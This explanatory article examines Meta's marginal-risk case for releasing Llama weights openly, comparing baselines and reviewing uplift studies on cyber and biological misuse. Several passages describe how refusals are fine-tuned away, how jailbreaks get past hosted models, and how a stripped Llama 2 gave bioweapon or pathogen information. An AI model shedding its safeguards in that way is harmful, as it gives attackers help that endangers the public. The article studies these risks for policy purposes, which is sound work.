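# Meta's marginal-risk argument for releasing Llama openly

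## What does it mean for an open release to add little risk?

Meta's marginal-risk argument is a defence of letting the public download advanced AI models. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began releasing its Llama language models this way in 2023. It argued that doing so added little danger compared with what attackers could already do using web search and other models, and that openness improved scrutiny and defence. In 2025 Meta wrote a version of this comparison into its rules for releasing models. The argument depends on how much risk a release adds, which in turn depends on what one compares the release with.

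### Weights and access

A language model turns a prompt into a reply using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it over a large amount of text and adjusting the weights until its output improves. Someone who has the weights, the code for running them and a suitable computer needs nothing more from the developer. Training is the expensive part. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) put the cost of training the Llama 2 series at around $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of processor time at February 2024 cloud prices. Adapting a finished model to a new purpose takes far less money and skill.

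A developer can offer closed access to a model by keeping the weights on its own servers. Users type into a chat page, or programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers compute the replies. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

There are steps between closed and open release, such as letting customers retrain a hosted model on their own examples ("fine-tuning") without seeing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes a seven-level scale of access and gives Llama 4 as an example of an open-weight model. Meta calls its releases open source, though most specialists do not, because the Llama licences restrict use and Meta supplies code for running the models but not for training them.

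### What a developer gives up

A developer that offers a model only through an interface can watch for patterns of abuse, update its filters, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, lists these powers and observes that the developer has none of them once users hold the weights. A downloaded copy runs on the user's own machine or on rented servers, and by default the developer can't see what the user asks. For many users, this privacy is part of the appeal. A hospital, for example, can process patient records without sending them to anyone.

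The developer also loses the power to withdraw the model. In March 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA weights to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and copies soon leaked to the public. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which hinders casual users, but a motivated user can look for a copy elsewhere. In the *Background* chapter of its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well a legal takedown request can work. Even so, a developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, while an open release cannot be undone. If someone finds a flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but users may not adopt it.

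The loss of safeguards is less clear-cut. Some safeguards are filters outside the model that screen prompts and replies, and anyone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but users can train the refusals away. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a small number of harmful examples is enough, and an attacker can get the model to write them. (Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, wrote the framework together.) Retraining the largest models takes serious computing power and expertise, but only one capable group has to do it, because it can then upload the model without its refusals for everyone else.

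Closed models' safeguards can fail too. Users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusals, and researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. In 2024 NTIA thought the technical understanding of how different safeguards compare was limited, and allowed that the protections available to closed models might turn out to matter a good deal. The risk added by publishing a model's weights therefore depends partly on how well its safeguards would have worked if the model had stayed closed.

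### The definition and the formula

Marginal risk is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it. The words "without it" need filling in, because an attacker who cannot have the new model still has something. The baseline, B, is the set of tools and information that the analyst assumes this attacker to have:

$$\text{marginal risk}(B) = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - E[\text{harm} \mid B]$$

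For a single kind of attack, expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average damage of a success. An open release can raise any of the three by tempting people who would not otherwise have tried, making attempts more likely to succeed, or letting successful attackers do more damage. It can also lower them if defenders use the model to fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them, so marginal risk can in principle be negative.

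Strictly, the only correct baseline is the world as it would be if the developer withheld the weights. Nobody can observe that world, so analysts choose a stand-in, and their choices vary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes an industry with no common baseline, in which developers use different ones, including human performance.

The NTIA definition names two comparisons. Marginal risks and benefits, for the agency, are those that widely available weights add compared with closed models or with other technologies more generally. It then sets three conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them:

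- The risk must be greater with open weights than with comparable closed-weight models.
- It must be greater than the risk from non-AI tools such as search engines, and from AI models outside the class of large models that the report covers (those with fewer than ten billion parameters, for instance).
- It must come from future releases, over and above the open weights already in circulation.

Most commenters to the agency wanted some version of this analysis. Meta asked for a comparison with pre-existing technologies and closed models. Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, made similar requests.

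NTIA said the comparison was meant to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risk and benefit. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and it admitted that its conditions are hard to test. Most researchers study models that are already out, so their results describe the baseline and give only indirect help in judging what the next release will add. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a release might therefore arrive too late to stop it. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency nonetheless concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights.

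### An invented example

Suppose an attacker attempting some harmful project succeeds 1.0% of the time with web search, 1.4% with the open models already available, 1.6% with closed models, and 1.7% with a new model whose weights a developer is about to publish. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Baseline | Success at baseline | Success with new model | Marginal risk (percentage points) | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
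|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.7 | 7 |
| Existing open models | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.3 | 3 |
| Closed models | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.1 | 1 |

The new model is the same in every row. A critic can correctly say that it raises the attacker's chances by 70%, and a defender that it raises them by about 6%, because they use different baselines. Which baseline is better depends on which alternatives the attacker can actually use. If all of them are available, a sensible attacker uses the best one, and the marginal risk is 0.1 points. NTIA's conditions, read strictly, give the same figure, since a risk has to exceed every comparison before it counts. But the 1.6% baseline holds only while closed models keep giving that much help. If their developers tighten the filters or ban the attacker, the next best tool is an existing open model, and the marginal risk of the release is 0.3 points.

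The percentages also leave out the number of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, closed models yield 16 successes and the new model 17. If people make another 200 attempts because the weights are free and unmonitored, the new model yields about 20 successes, so the release has added about four, not the one shown in the table. Whether one extra success in a thousand attempts is "little" also depends on the damage each success does. It probably is little for an email scam but not for a pandemic, and the formula doesn't specify where to draw the line.

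### Total risk, added risk and the risk of publishing

People who ask whether a model is risky may be asking any of three questions. The first is how large its total risk is. In the example, that is the 1.7% multiplied by attempts and damage, with no baseline subtracted. Established safety-critical industries mostly judge total risk, by estimating what remains after safeguards and checking it against a fixed standard of what is acceptable. A model's marginal risk can be low even when the total is very high. If every model on the market gave attackers a 40% chance of success, one more such model would add almost no risk. The total can also grow through many releases that each add a little.

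They may instead want to know what the model adds to the tools attackers already have, which is the comparison in the table. Or they may want to know what publishing the weights adds, which requires a comparison with the same model behind an interface. Suppose an attacker using the new model through a monitored interface that refuses most harmful requests would succeed 1.2% of the time. Publishing the weights then raises the success rate with that model by 0.5 points, to 1.7%, an increase the table doesn't show. If other companies' closed models still give the attacker a 1.6% success rate, the attacker would have used those instead, so publishing adds only the same 0.1 points as before.

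Mixing up the last two questions leads to wrong conclusions from sound experiments. If volunteers using a hosted chatbot with its refusals intact do no better than volunteers with a search engine, that result is much weaker evidence about a downloaded copy with the refusals removed than about the hosted chatbot. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that closed access is safe. An analyst who uses a restricted release as the baseline has to examine how well its defences work in practice. It is still unsettled how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this question among its uncertainties.

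### The six steps of Kapoor and Bommasani

Real attackers do not come with success rates attached. A policy brief by Bommasani and others had already invited practitioners to think about open models relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts. Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure, borrowed in part from computer security, for assessing one kind of misuse at a time. Their 25 authors were mostly academics and staff of non-profit groups. One, Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta, and others worked for Hugging Face and GitHub, which host open models. The steps are these:

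1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, the people who might attempt it, their resources and the way they would go about it. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate treatment.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm society faces without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, again without open models. These may be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like the laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
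4. Give the evidence of marginal risk. A language model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates a risk that was there before. An image model that users can fine-tune to produce sexual pictures of a particular person introduces a new one.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the new risk, allowing for defences that do not exist yet and for the help that open models might give in building them.
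6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

They then applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Gopal and others, who studied whether open weights would widen access to pandemic pathogens, described the threat clearly but did not compare the models with information on the internet. Musser's work on disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but did not count the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues expect to be the larger expense. Hazell studied scam emails tailored to their victims but did not examine whether open models would help such emails get past the protections built into email services and operating systems.

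The exception was a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material by Thiel and others. They measured the existing problem, finding that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they studied was photorealistic and computer-generated, and traced most of the generated images to the openly available Stable Diffusion models. They also reviewed the possible defences and their weaknesses.

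Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. On its own, such a study does not show whether open models increase the risk, and the paper does not treat a lack of evidence for marginal risk as proof that there is none.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses marginal risk in two cases and reaches different conclusions. It judges the current marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had other tools for this, defenders could use the same models on systems to which they had better access, and ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted the flaw in a piece of vulnerable code. It judges the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Many of the image models run on a phone or laptop, users easily get round the guardrails, and a non-expert with a ready-made fine-tuned model can do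 what used to take skill with Photoshop. Assessing marginal risk therefore does not automatically favour open release. The low rating for vulnerabilities also depends on stated assumptions, chiefly that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions date from early 2024 and need rechecking as new models arrive.

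The six steps were not offered as a rule for deciding on releases. They provide no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, leave out what is lost by withholding a model, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Their main requirement, a measured comparison with a stated baseline, has proved hard to meet. In 2026, Tse and colleagues still found that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

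## What was Meta's case for releasing Llama, and what did it compare Llama with?

When Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023, it argued that researchers needed access to large language models to study them, and it treated limits on that access as a safety measure. It made the marginal-risk argument, comparing Llama with search engines and other models, only after the first model's weights had leaked and Meta had decided to publish the weights of later Llama models.

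### From vetted researchers to open download

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered models in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (weights). It argued that few groups could afford to train or run such models, and that this lack of access held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. To "prevent misuse", Meta required a non-commercial licence and approved applicants case by case.

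Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that they had trained the model only on publicly available data, two-thirds of it from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. They chose such data partly so that Meta would be free to share the model. They found that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks, and that the largest version was competitive with the best closed models they tested against. They also named four notable earlier models trained on public data (OPT, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and GLM) and judged none of them competitive with those closed models. Meta could therefore hardly have defended LLaMA in February 2023 by pointing to open models that were just as good.

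CyberScoop reported that about a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link for Llama on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. On 6 March, Reuters quoted Meta's view that vetting applicants "allows us to balance responsibility and openness" (Nellis, 2023, *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*).

In June two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. According to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they thought the vetting was minimal and objected that anyone could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight". In the letter, published by the U.S. Senate, they said that ChatGPT would refuse to write a letter from someone's son who needs money to get out of a difficult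 situation, but LLaMA would write it. They were comparing LLaMA with a closed model whose refusals worked, the least favourable baseline for Meta. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach".

Meta published Llama 2 the following month and dropped the vetting. Anyone who accepted the licence and a list of prohibited uses could download it, for business as well as research. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers argued that outsiders would help find the model's faults, that small businesses would save the cost of training their own, and that expertise would spread beyond a few large companies. They accepted that people might use the model for misinformation or for "retrieving information about topics like bioterrorism or cybercrime", but did not compare this danger with what the same people could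 already do without it.

Meta's researchers did use the word "marginal" when describing their safety testing. More than 350 people tried to provoke harmful answers, and Meta ran specific tests on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The researchers wrote that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". Here "marginal" seems to mean slight, since they named no baseline and published no data from the weapons tests.

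Meta did publish a comparison of refusals between ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat, the version trained to refuse. Raters judged answers to roughly 2,000 hostile prompts, and Llama 2-Chat broke the safety guidelines about as often as ChatGPT or less often. But this result applies only to the chat version with its training intact, and Meta also released the underlying model without that training. On one test of toxic language, the largest underlying model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for its chat version.

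### The argument of 2024

Meta set out its fuller case in two documents. In March 2024 Meta sent the NTIA a 48-page submission on models with widely available weights, which described its release process as "anchored on assessing the differential (or 'marginal') risk". In July Zuckerberg published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside the Llama 3.1 models. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

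1. The right measure of a release is its marginal risk.
2. Without Llama, attackers still have search engines and older tools, which already give them much of the same help.
3. They also have other models, including open ones as capable as the closed ones.
4. Keeping a model closed does not reliably keep it from attackers, because its filters can fail and its weights can leak.
5. If American companies stop publishing models, developers in other countries will supply them.
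6. Openness also lowers risk, because outsiders find faults and defenders can use the models.
7. Therefore a responsible open release adds little risk, and may reduce it.

Meta therefore asked the government to minimise restrictions on open models and to weigh their benefits against "cognizable marginal risks".

The argument uses several baselines:

| Baseline | Meta's wording | What the comparison supports |
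|---|---|---|
| Older technology | "preexisting technologies" | Language models do not add to familiar threats such as phishing |
| Web search | "Google or other search results" | A model trained on public text reveals little that is new |
| Other open models | "equally capable open source models" | Withholding weights does not withhold the capability |
| Closed models | "API safeguards are fallible" | Closed access is not necessarily safer |
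| Leaked or stolen models | "closed models leaked or stolen" | Withheld weights may get out anyway |
| Foreign models | "a vacuum that other countries would be eager to fill" | American restrictions would not stop the supply |

Meta's argument needs only one comparison to hold for each kind of attacker, because marginal risk is low if an attacker already has one good alternative. A state's intelligence service may be able to steal a closed model, while a lone amateur probably cannot. Meta's submission mostly considered capable attackers. It described many malicious actors as well resourced, and wrote of a "small, determined group" who would go to extreme lengths to get hold of technology. Publishing weights helps such people least. It could do more for attackers with less skill and money, whom Meta discussed much less.

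### Older technology and web search

The submission's one worked example of a comparison with older technology was phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or install malicious software. Meta accepted that language models could write sophisticated phishing emails at scale. It argued that they did not necessarily increase the risk, because criminals have long phished without them and the harm comes only when someone receives the email and acts on it. The best defences, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, work regardless of who or what wrote the message. Meta also cited research by Heiding, Schneier and others showing that language models are good at spotting phishing.

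The point about defences is the strongest part of this argument. The point about recipients is weaker, because even a more convincing phishing email depends on someone acting on it. Writing better emails at scale could raise both the number of attempts and their success rate, but Meta estimated neither. The example also compares language models in general with what came before them, so it does not isolate the effect of publishing weights, and a defender could use a closed model to detect phishing.

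For chemical and biological weapons, where one success could do far more damage, Meta told the NTIA that it had engaged outside experts to help test future models, but it gave no results.

The submission never names web search as a baseline, although Zuckerberg had already made that comparison at a Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Tristan Harris, who directs the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, said at the forum that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to two people cited by the Press Herald. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he also agreed that open systems carry some risk.

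Harris and Zuckerberg compared Llama with different things. Harris had shown how cheaply a user could remove Llama's refusals, which matters if the alternative is a hosted model that keeps them. Zuckerberg compared the answer Llama then gave with what was already on the web. Both could be right, because a model may repeat published instructions and still help someone who would not have found or understood them.

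In the July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg made web search the "starting point" for thinking about harm. He asked whether a model could help people do more harm than they could with what they quickly find through "Google or other search results". He reasoned that the models learn from information already on the internet. The first LLaMA was also trained on public data.

This shows at most that a model contains few new facts. It doesn't show how much the model helps a person select facts, understand them and fix mistakes. Someone with a chemistry textbook and a tutor may get further than someone with the textbook alone, even if the tutor knows nothing that isn't in the book. Finding out whether Llama gave that kind of help would take experiments with a search-only control group, and Meta reported none in the submission.

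Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, an analysis published the same day as the letter, called the reasoning sound enough for models that did little more than repeat their training data, but expressed less confidence in it for models that could reason and carry out complex plans. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, told the newsletter that the next advances would come from models that solve problems in several steps and take actions online for their users. Web search does neither, so comparing models with it would become less informative if Meta's plans succeeded.

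### Other open models

In its submission, Meta referred to the "current general availability of equally capable open source models". It argued that open and closed models were converging, and that open models would go on to match and exceed closed ones. It added that there was "no empirical evidence or reason to believe otherwise".

Meta's main example was that Llama 2 outperformed GPT-3 on many benchmarks. But GPT-3 dated from 2020, and Meta's researchers had written that the Llama 2 models "still lag behind other models like GPT-4". Meta also listed Falcon, Vicuna and Mistral as open models that were catching up, though the Llama 2 researchers had said that Vicuna fell short of its closed counterparts. The examples are better evidence that open models were improving than that they had already caught up.

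The NTIA had asked how long it usually takes for an open model to match a closed one. This is the most important number for the comparison. If open models are a year behind, publishing a frontier model gives attackers an open model that capable a year sooner, and the added harm is whatever they do with it in that year. If the gap is a few weeks, the release changes little. Meta replied that it was "not possible to generally estimate this timeframe". Most of the variables it listed, such as the complexity of the application and the skill of the developer, concern how a customer sets up a finished model and have little bearing on how fast open models catch up.

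Zuckerberg returned to this theme in July to explain why openness would not hurt Meta commercially. In a passage quoted by Siegler, he wrote that because AI development was so competitive, opening a model "isn't giving away a massive advantage over the next best models". If he was right, an open model would also give attackers little advantage over the next best model, provided that they could use that one. But the next best model might be closed and have working safeguards, and then the two models could differ more in what attackers could do with them than in capability.

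Meta measured Llama's benefits against a different baseline from the one it used for risks. It told the NTIA that open models gave small businesses and researchers a foundation that would otherwise have been too expensive. That is true if nobody else offers a comparable model for free. But if equally capable open models are generally available, as Meta assumed when discussing risk, these users could have built on one of those instead, and Llama's added benefit is small as well. Meta could reply that Llama's benefits also come from its safety tools, documentation and American origin. These don't depend on Llama being more capable than the alternatives, but they are a narrower benefit than access to AI itself.

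### Closed models that fail or leak

Meta told the NTIA that "a closed approach is not necessarily safer", because users get around the safeguards on hosted models, employees steal secrets, and weights can leak by accident or through an attack. It pointed to recent model leaks and to the arrest of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. In a passage of his letter reproduced by the blogger Hasnain, Zuckerberg argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because adversaries are "great at espionage" and stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive is "relatively easy".

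A possible leak reduces the marginal risk of publishing, but by how much depends on its probability. Suppose that withheld weights have a probability $p$ of escaping. Then:

$$\text{marginal risk} = H_{\text{published}} - \left[(1-p)\,H_{\text{hosted}} + p\,H_{\text{leaked}}\right]$$

The three $H$ terms are the expected harm from the model if the developer publishes its weights, keeps them on its own servers, or loses them. If a leaked model does as much harm as a published one, the expression simplifies to:

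$$\text{marginal risk} = (1-p)\,(H_{\text{published}} - H_{\text{hosted}})$$

With a hypothetical 20% chance of a leak, publishing would still add 80% of the risk it would add if leaks were impossible. The added risk disappears only if a leak is certain.

Meta argued that a leaked model could be worse than a published one, because outsiders would have had no chance to study it and only its developer would know how to limit the damage. But a thief may keep the copy private, and then far fewer attackers get to use it. Meta didn't estimate the chance of a leak or the harm it would cause. Its own experience with LLaMA is an imperfect guide, because Meta had sent those weights to outside researchers, while a company that keeps the only copies on its own servers has fewer people to trust.

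Meta first said that closed models are "not necessarily safer", then made the bolder claim that the benefits of openness "in general, make open foundation models a safer option". Leaks and failed filters support the first claim because they show that closed models have risks of their own, but they don't show that open models have fewer. Meta based the second claim on outside scrutiny and help to defenders, which would have to outweigh what a developer loses by giving up control. In the same answer, Meta called for more work on benchmarks to compare the safeguards of open and closed models, which suggests that the measurements needed to rank them did not yet exist.

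### Models from other countries

Meta warned that if the United States restricted open models, others would fill the gap, "with no guarantee that the models provided would reflect our values". It cited claims by developers in China and the United Arab Emirates about their own models' performance as evidence of foreign competition.

Unlike the others, this comparison is about a law, which would bind every American developer at once. If Meta alone held back one version of Llama, other American companies could still publish their models, so the same gap need not open up. The comparison also concerns a different kind of harm. When the NTIA asked which risks were the most severe, Meta named American restrictions on open models while other countries pressed ahead. It was counting lost growth, lost influence and the spread of censored models. Those losses may be serious, but they do not measure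 how much a Llama release helps someone planning an attack. Even as a claim about attackers, the argument needs an estimate of how soon foreign developers would publish models of the same quality, and Meta offered none.

### The risks and exceptions Meta accepted

Meta conceded to the NTIA that open release has risks, because a developer cannot patch open weights or reliably recall them, and a skilled user could remove a model's guardrails. It therefore emphasized assessing models before release, and it did not claim that openness was right for every model.

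Meta wrote that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced." It said it would decide case by case and might release some highly advanced models to researchers first. It gave two examples of models whose weights it had withheld from the public. The company published a demonstration and a paper for Audiobox, which generates audio, but gave the model only to a small group of researchers because such tools raise concerns about voice impersonation. It also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity, but gave no reason.

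Meta could have made the same argument for releasing Audiobox as it made about phishing. Criminals impersonated people over the telephone long before AI, and the harm comes only when the listener believes the voice. It seems reasonable to reply that copying a particular person's voice adds more to the old methods than writing another fraudulent email does, so a marginal-risk analysis should treat the two differently. But Meta published no measurements for either case, so readers cannot check whether the difference in risk justified its decisions.

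### Meta's commercial reasons

Meta also had business reasons to release Llama. In their letter, quoted in ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*, the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Outside developers improve Llama at no cost to Meta, and a free model undercuts companies that sell subscriptions but doesn't threaten Meta's advertising income, as Platformer pointed out. Zuckerberg called his experience of building on Apple's closed platform a "major reason" for wanting open AI, according to Shibu's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* (2024). The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field. When Zuckerberg argued for openness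 again in August 2026, he warned against concentrated control of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. PPC Land found no mention of advertising in a 6,542-word letter from that month. These motives don't make the safety argument wrong, but Meta gained from the releases and also chose the baselines, which is a good reason to want outside measurements. Meta had also told the NTIA that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", given the cost of training. A decision to publish or withhold a model is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how dangerous Meta thought it was.

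## Did Llama give an attacker more than web search?

Researchers can use uplift studies to test Meta's comparison with web search. These studies give the same task to a control group with only baseline tools, such as a search engine, and to a group that has a model as well. If a model trained on public text adds little to a search engine, the second group should do hardly better than the first. Studies of early models, including Llama 3, mostly support Meta's claim, but studies of closed models from 2025 do not, at least for work done at a computer.

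### Finding a fact and using it

A search engine finds documents, but the reader must choose between them, combine them into one plan and work out why a step failed. A chatbot can attempt all of this, and can answer follow-up questions about the reader's own case.

Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, argues in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information. It adds that a website cannot help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process, whereas a sufficiently advanced model could act as an assistant.

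However, the help may be small. Models make up facts and references, and a beginner would struggle to notice. Laboratory work also takes skills that people learn by watching and practising, and a written answer may be a poor substitute.

### A Llama 2 without refusals

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, described an early experiment with Llama 2. At a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 17 people, whose backgrounds in biology ranged from none to graduate study, tried to find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. They questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2 model, one that kept Meta's refusals and one that outside developers had retrained, for about $200, to answer everything. The researchers told participants to make their pretended malicious intentions obvious,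 so that the version with refusals could stand in for a future model with reliable safeguards.

The original version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the retrained one nearly always tried to help. No participant collected enough information in the one to three hours allowed, though one came very close. Invented references and other errors wasted much of the participants' time. The researchers, who already knew what to look for, got all the key information for one route from the retrained model in under an hour.

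The experiment shows what happens when someone removes a model's refusals. It can't show whether the model helps an attacker more than web search does, because no group worked with a search engine alone, as Kapoor and colleagues noted in their review. The essay *Propaganda or Science* made a similar complaint about the biological-risk research cited in a policy paper, which it read as arguing for a ban on powerful open models. It found that, apart from statements by Anthropic, the evidence amounted to one experiment "without a control group".

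Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that enough information to map out several routes was already online and in scientific publications, but claimed that a model lets people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." This is plausible, but the hackathon could not test it because the organisers had told everyone to try. It also could not test their main conclusion, which was about future, more capable models.

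### Meta's studies of Llama 3

Meta ran the missing comparison on its next generation of models and reported two uplift studies in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

For the cyber study, Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices. They first tried to break into a simulated computer system using only the open internet. Then they tried a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B, the largest model. Neither the novices nor the experts did significantly better with the model.

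The chemical and biological study gave teams of two, with either no formal training or a moderate amount, six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Control teams had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 with tools for searching the web, running code and consulting hundreds of preloaded papers. Experts scored the plans, and Meta found no significant improvement among the teams with Llama 3. It concluded that there was a low risk of the release increasing the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

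Studies of other models from that period fit this result. RAND (2024) asked teams of researchers to plan a biological attack as if they were attackers, and randomly chose which teams could use a language model as well as the internet. Anthropic describes a 2023 experiment, similar in design to its own later trials, that found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise concluded that chatbots from 2023 had not significantly increased biological risk. In early studies, people with only the internet obtained weapon-related information at similar rates to people who also had AI.

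### What "no significant uplift" means

A difference is not statistically significant if chance could easily have produced it, but there may still be a real effect. A small study, or one in which people's results vary widely, can miss a large effect.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures behind Meta's cyber result. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. Individual results varied so much that neither difference was significant, and Meta's researchers acknowledged that their study could detect only large effects. The study therefore could not confirm or rule out a real gain of 22% for novices, which would be worth knowing about.

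Everyone worked without the model first, so some of the novices' gain may have come from practice. But some volunteers may have been short of time in the second stage or reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers, which would have hidden a benefit. Meta could have separated these effects by giving half the volunteers the model first.

There is better evidence that Llama 3 was of little use in carrying out attacks. Even with its help, no novice completed either challenge. When Meta let the models attack a test machine on their own, every attempt to exploit a vulnerability failed.

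The chemical and biological study compared separate groups, and Meta calculated in advance how many teams it needed. But Meta published neither the number of teams nor their scores, so readers can't tell how large an uplift the study might have missed. Meta also didn't make clear whether the models still refused harmful requests. If they did, the result is weaker evidence about a downloaded copy whose owner has removed the refusals.

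### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a null result in much more detail in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested closed models, not Llama, and measured what people could do in a physical laboratory.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a standard research virus, and nobody taught them the techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, with chatbots and AI summaries in search results blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

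The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), against five with only the internet (6.6%). Uplift can be written as a ratio:

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{\text{success rate with models}}{\text{success rate with the internet only}} = \frac{5.2\%}{6.6\%} \approx 0.79$$

The group with models succeeded slightly less often than the group without, but two more successes would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

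After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models reducing successes by about a quarter, making no difference, or doubling the success rate, but a tripling lies outside the interval.

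Hong and colleagues put the probability that the ratio is above 1 at 85.5%, so the evidence leans towards some benefit. Other measures lean the same way. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

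The researchers estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is lower than the total of about 2.9 that three independent tasks would give if each had an uplift of 1.42. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the estimate gives about 8.7%, or two extra successes for every hundred novices who spend eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. That increase is small for most purposes, but perhaps not for a weapon that could start a pandemic.

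Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from text. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong answers in the cloning task, which required analyzing genetic sequences. Heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture than light users.

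Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result of 1.42 as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but their participants were beginners with four hours of training in how to use a chatbot.

### Planning and problem-solving at a computer

Models made a much larger difference in a study that involved no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others also had several leading models from 2025. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, well above the ratio of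 1 that would mean no effect.

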